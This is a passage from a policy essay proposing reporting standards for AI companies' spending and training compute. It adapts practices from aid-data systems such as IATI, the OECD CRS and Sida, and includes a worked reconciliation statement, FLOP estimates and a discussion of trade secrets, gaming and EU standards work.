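The International Aid Transparency Initiative (IATI), a standard for publishing aid data, separates promises from payments by giving each transaction a code. Its *Transaction Type* list has separate codes for pledges, commitments, money passed to another organisation, money spent on goods and services, and share purchases. If Amazon and Anthropic reported this way, a reader could tell Amazon's investment in Anthropic from Anthropic's payments for computing.

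IATI's *Transaction* requires every entry to have a type, a value and a date, and prohibits future dates. It also recommends identifying the activities that the money comes from and goes to, so that readers can trace the money from one organisation's report to the next. Planned spending goes in a separate budget with an amount for each financial year. A budget like this from OpenAI would show whether its lower spending total of February 2026 was a real cut.

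When a commitment changes, IATI's *Budgets* calls for a new positive or negative entry, so that the entries add up to the current total. Under this rule, Anthropic's agreement with Google would have an original entry of $114.5 billion and a later one of $6.8 billion, for a total of $121.3 billion, and readers could still see how the commitment had changed.

Good codes have not been enough to make aid figures agree. *A methodology for merging IATI and CRS data* (Honey, 2022) compared totals for Ethiopia from IATI and the OECD's Creditor Reporting System. The IATI total was $52.6 billion and the OECD total was $41.7 billion. They add up to $94.3 billion, but the merged total was $63.9 billion after duplicates were removed. The merge, which also covered three other countries, took a team of researchers many months, partly because organisations used different names in the two systems. The United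 Nations Population Fund, for example, appeared under its full name in one and as UNFPA in the other.

The two systems also make opposite trade-offs between speed and reliability. Publish What You Fund's *A methodology for merging development assistance data from IATI and OECD-DAC CRS* (2022) explains that IATI data appears without a fixed delay, but publication is voluntary and no official source verifies it. The OECD verifies its data and publishes it 12 to 18 months late. In an evaluation of aid transparency, Oxford Policy Management judged data quality "not bad, but not good enough" and found that this caused distrust.

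Donors avoid some of the delay by reporting to the OECD twice. They send preliminary totals early in the year and detailed entries in the second half, and the OECD checks the entries against the totals (OECD, *Creditor Reporting System*, 2024). Erben and colleagues propose a similar sequence for training compute, with a notice three to four weeks before training, details when training ends, and another update when the model is final.

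Even with codes, the same money can appear in several organisations' reports as it moves from a donor to the people who spend it. Development Initiatives largely avoids double counting by analysing governments, development banks and multilateral agencies separately, because little money moves between members of the same group. Analysts could likewise analyse chipmakers, cloud companies and AI developers separately. But SpaceX both rents computing to Anthropic and develops its own models, so analysts would have to divide its figures between two groups.

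Sweden's aid agency, Sida, publishes its statistics in three places and explains on a web page why the figures differ. For example, some data is fixed once a year while other data keeps changing, and exchange rates move. An AI company could write a similar page in an afternoon. It would be more useful if it also gave the share of the difference that each reason accounts for, which Sida's page does not.

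### A reconciliation statement

A reconciliation statement adds those amounts. For the invented programme it would look like this:

| Step | $ million | Field that changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Spending announced for the five years** | **1,000** | |
| Less amounts not yet under contract | −400 | Stage |
| **Signed contracts** | **600** | |
| Less contracted computing for later years | −450 | Stage and period |
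| **Computing used in year one** | **150** | |
| Less serving customers | −60 | Activities |
| **Research in year one** | **90** | |
| Less other research (61) and safety research (9) | −70 | Activities |
| **Final training run** | **20** | |

Two people who quote $1 billion and $20 million can now see that their figures are consistent. Other figures can be calculated from the same lines. Subtracting $30 million of unpaid bills from the $150 million gives the $120 million that the treasurer reports. Adding the $61 million of other research to the $20 million final run gives $81 million, the broader cost of the model.

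An auditor can check each step against a different set of records. The contracts show the $600 million and how much of it falls in later years, and invoices show the $150 million. The auditor needs the job logs to divide that $150 million among customers, research and safety. The statement should mark any amount that the company found only by subtraction, because errors in the other lines change that amount too. If the company had missed $10 million of customer traffic, for instance, "other research" would be $10 million too high and the statement would still add up.

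Moving from dollars to operations takes multiplication, so errors grow or shrink with the amounts. At $2 an hour, $20 million buys 10 million hours on H100 chips. At 40% utilisation, they would perform about

10⁷ hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 = 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

At prices between $1.50 and $3 an hour, the same $20 million could buy between 9.5 × 10²⁴ and 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a range that includes the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The company should therefore prepare a separate statement for compute, starting from its logs of chips and hours. The two statements can share a list of activities.

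The following year's statement would also explain how each total had changed. Suppose the company signs another $200 million of contracts, cancels $50 million, and starts including $30 million of electricity that it used to leave out. Its contract total rises 30%, from $600 million to $780 million, but would have risen only 25% under the old definition. A reader who saw only the two totals would overestimate the growth because they couldn't subtract the $30 million added by the new definition.

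### One definition or several

A single mandatory definition makes companies easy to compare and gives them less room to pick the most flattering figure. A law with a threshold needs one anyway, because otherwise the same developer could be above the threshold under one definition and below it under another.

A single reported figure can change sharply when a small difference moves an item across the threshold for being counted. According to the Center for Global Development, the EU's borrowing costs fell in 2011, which made its loans to developing countries slightly more generous and brought them above the 25% "grant element" needed to count as official aid. Reported aid rose although the EU was lending about as much as before, and a loan with a 24% grant element helps a country almost as much as one with 25%. If donors had reported all their loans, with the aid portion on a separate line,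 readers could have seen how little had changed.

A single definition also can't answer every question, because different questions need different totals. A regulator may want to know how capable a model might be, an investor may want its full cost, and a competitor may want to know what it would take to copy it. Experts disagree even about the regulator's question. Casper and colleagues would leave out work done only to reduce risk to society, while Erben and colleagues warn against judging techniques by their purpose, because safety techniques can also make models more capable. Itemised accounts let each side calculate its own total, though they would still have to agree on which work to list as safety work.

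Several labelled figures would still be hard to compare without a common reference point. A company that published five figures would need ten reconciliations to connect every pair directly. If one figure served as an anchor and the others had to reconcile to it, four would be enough, because a reader could get from any figure to any other through the anchor.

The better arrangement is therefore the one in Regulation G, with one required figure and any number of labelled alternatives, each reconciled to it. The required figure should be the one that is easiest to check, even if another is more meaningful. For spending, that would usually be the accrued expense for a financial year, because companies already record it and auditors examine it. For compute, it could be the total capacity of all the chips a company used during a period, including idle time, because suppliers and electricity companies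 hold independent evidence of it. The reconciliation would then show how judgements about what counts as research or safety affect the other figures.

The standard should still ban some labels. The SEC's staff consider that a measure can be so misleading that no explanation could fix it. A good candidate for a ban is "cost of developing the model" when the figure covers only the final run, because "cost of the final training run" is just as short and is true.

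### Cost, secrecy and gaming

How much work reporting takes depends mostly on how detailed the items are. A developer already needs invoices, contracts and chip hours to run its business, and the template adds little beyond writing down what they cover. Classifying every job by purpose takes much more work. CSET argues that publicly available accounting tools would save small companies from inventing their own practices, and it suggests that computing providers could send customers usage reports in a standard format. The GHG Protocol's experience with hourly matching suggests that companies will resist detail they consider excessive. Small developers could give totals and a list of exclusions, and only the largest would have to provide a full breakdown.

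Trade secrets are a more serious objection, because figures that look harmless separately can reveal more together. If a company publishes 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a dense model with 100 billion parameters, a competitor can work out the amount of training data:

3 × 10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 10¹¹) = 5 × 10¹³, or 50 trillion tokens.

Companies used to publish this kind of information voluntarily. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* points out that OpenAI described GPT-3's architecture, training and data in detail in 2020, and that Google published research in 2022 on how compute, data and architecture affect a model's abilities. Disclosure didn't stop those companies from growing, but this is weaker evidence about disclosure in 2026, when a design advantage is worth far more money and publishing detailed methods could also help people build dangerous models.

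A fuller report for the regulator than for the public would meet most of this objection:

| Field | Public report | Regulator's report |
|---|---|---|
| Stage and period | Yearly totals for each stage | Contracts, cancellation rights and payment schedules |
| Activities | A few broad categories | Separate amounts for every disputed item |
| Reporting organisation | Companies included | Chips and hours at each site |
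| Unit and conversion | Totals in one unit, with the rates | Hours on each type of chip |
| Method and error | Method and likely range | Utilisation records, parameters and training tokens |
| Denominator | The total used, in words | The amount of that total |
| Changes | Amount of each main change | The contracts or jobs behind it |

Both versions must come from the same accounts and give the same totals. Otherwise, the public version would add another figure to reconcile. Sida already does something similar when it reviews its data for security before publication and withholds some sensitive details to protect partner organisations.

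The public would have to trust the regulator about whatever it couldn't see. Where even a total is sensitive, a company could publish a range, such as 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The range would hide the amount of training data in the example fairly well and still show that the model was above the EU's threshold.

Companies could also try to game the template. A company could reduce its reported total by moving experiments to an affiliate, so the field for the reporting organisation should cover the whole corporate group and any outside company that works mainly for it. Reports should cover consecutive periods without gaps, so that a company can't improve its safety percentage by choosing a favourable week. The rule on recalculating earlier figures makes it harder to present a new definition as progress.

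None of this would catch a company that left a training run out of its records. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. Such a model might have used unreported compute, but it might also have had better data or a clever design, so its performance would justify only further questions.

### Work on standards

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing the technical standards that support the EU's AI Act. In October 2025 they agreed to speed up the work by having a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, so that the standards would be ready by the last quarter of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The programme mainly concerns high-risk AI systems and covers subjects such as risk management, data quality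 and human oversight. Article 40 of the Act also requires the Commission to request standards on documenting the resources that AI systems use, in order to save energy, and these could include rules for counting compute.

ISO's *Guidance on machine learning model training efficiency optimization* (June 2026) describes what affects training efficiency and can help developers compare training methods. Such a comparison needs a consistent measure of the resources each method uses, but it doesn't need rules for counting shared experiments or another company's teacher model in a total.

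Standards for environmental reporting may arrive sooner than standards for safety or finance, and they could define the same terms differently. The Sustainable AI Coalition defines "AI compute" to include the hardware and software needed for inference and validation as well as training. That makes sense for measuring environmental impact, but it is much broader than the training compute in the EU's threshold. A company that reported under both definitions would also need to reconcile the two figures.
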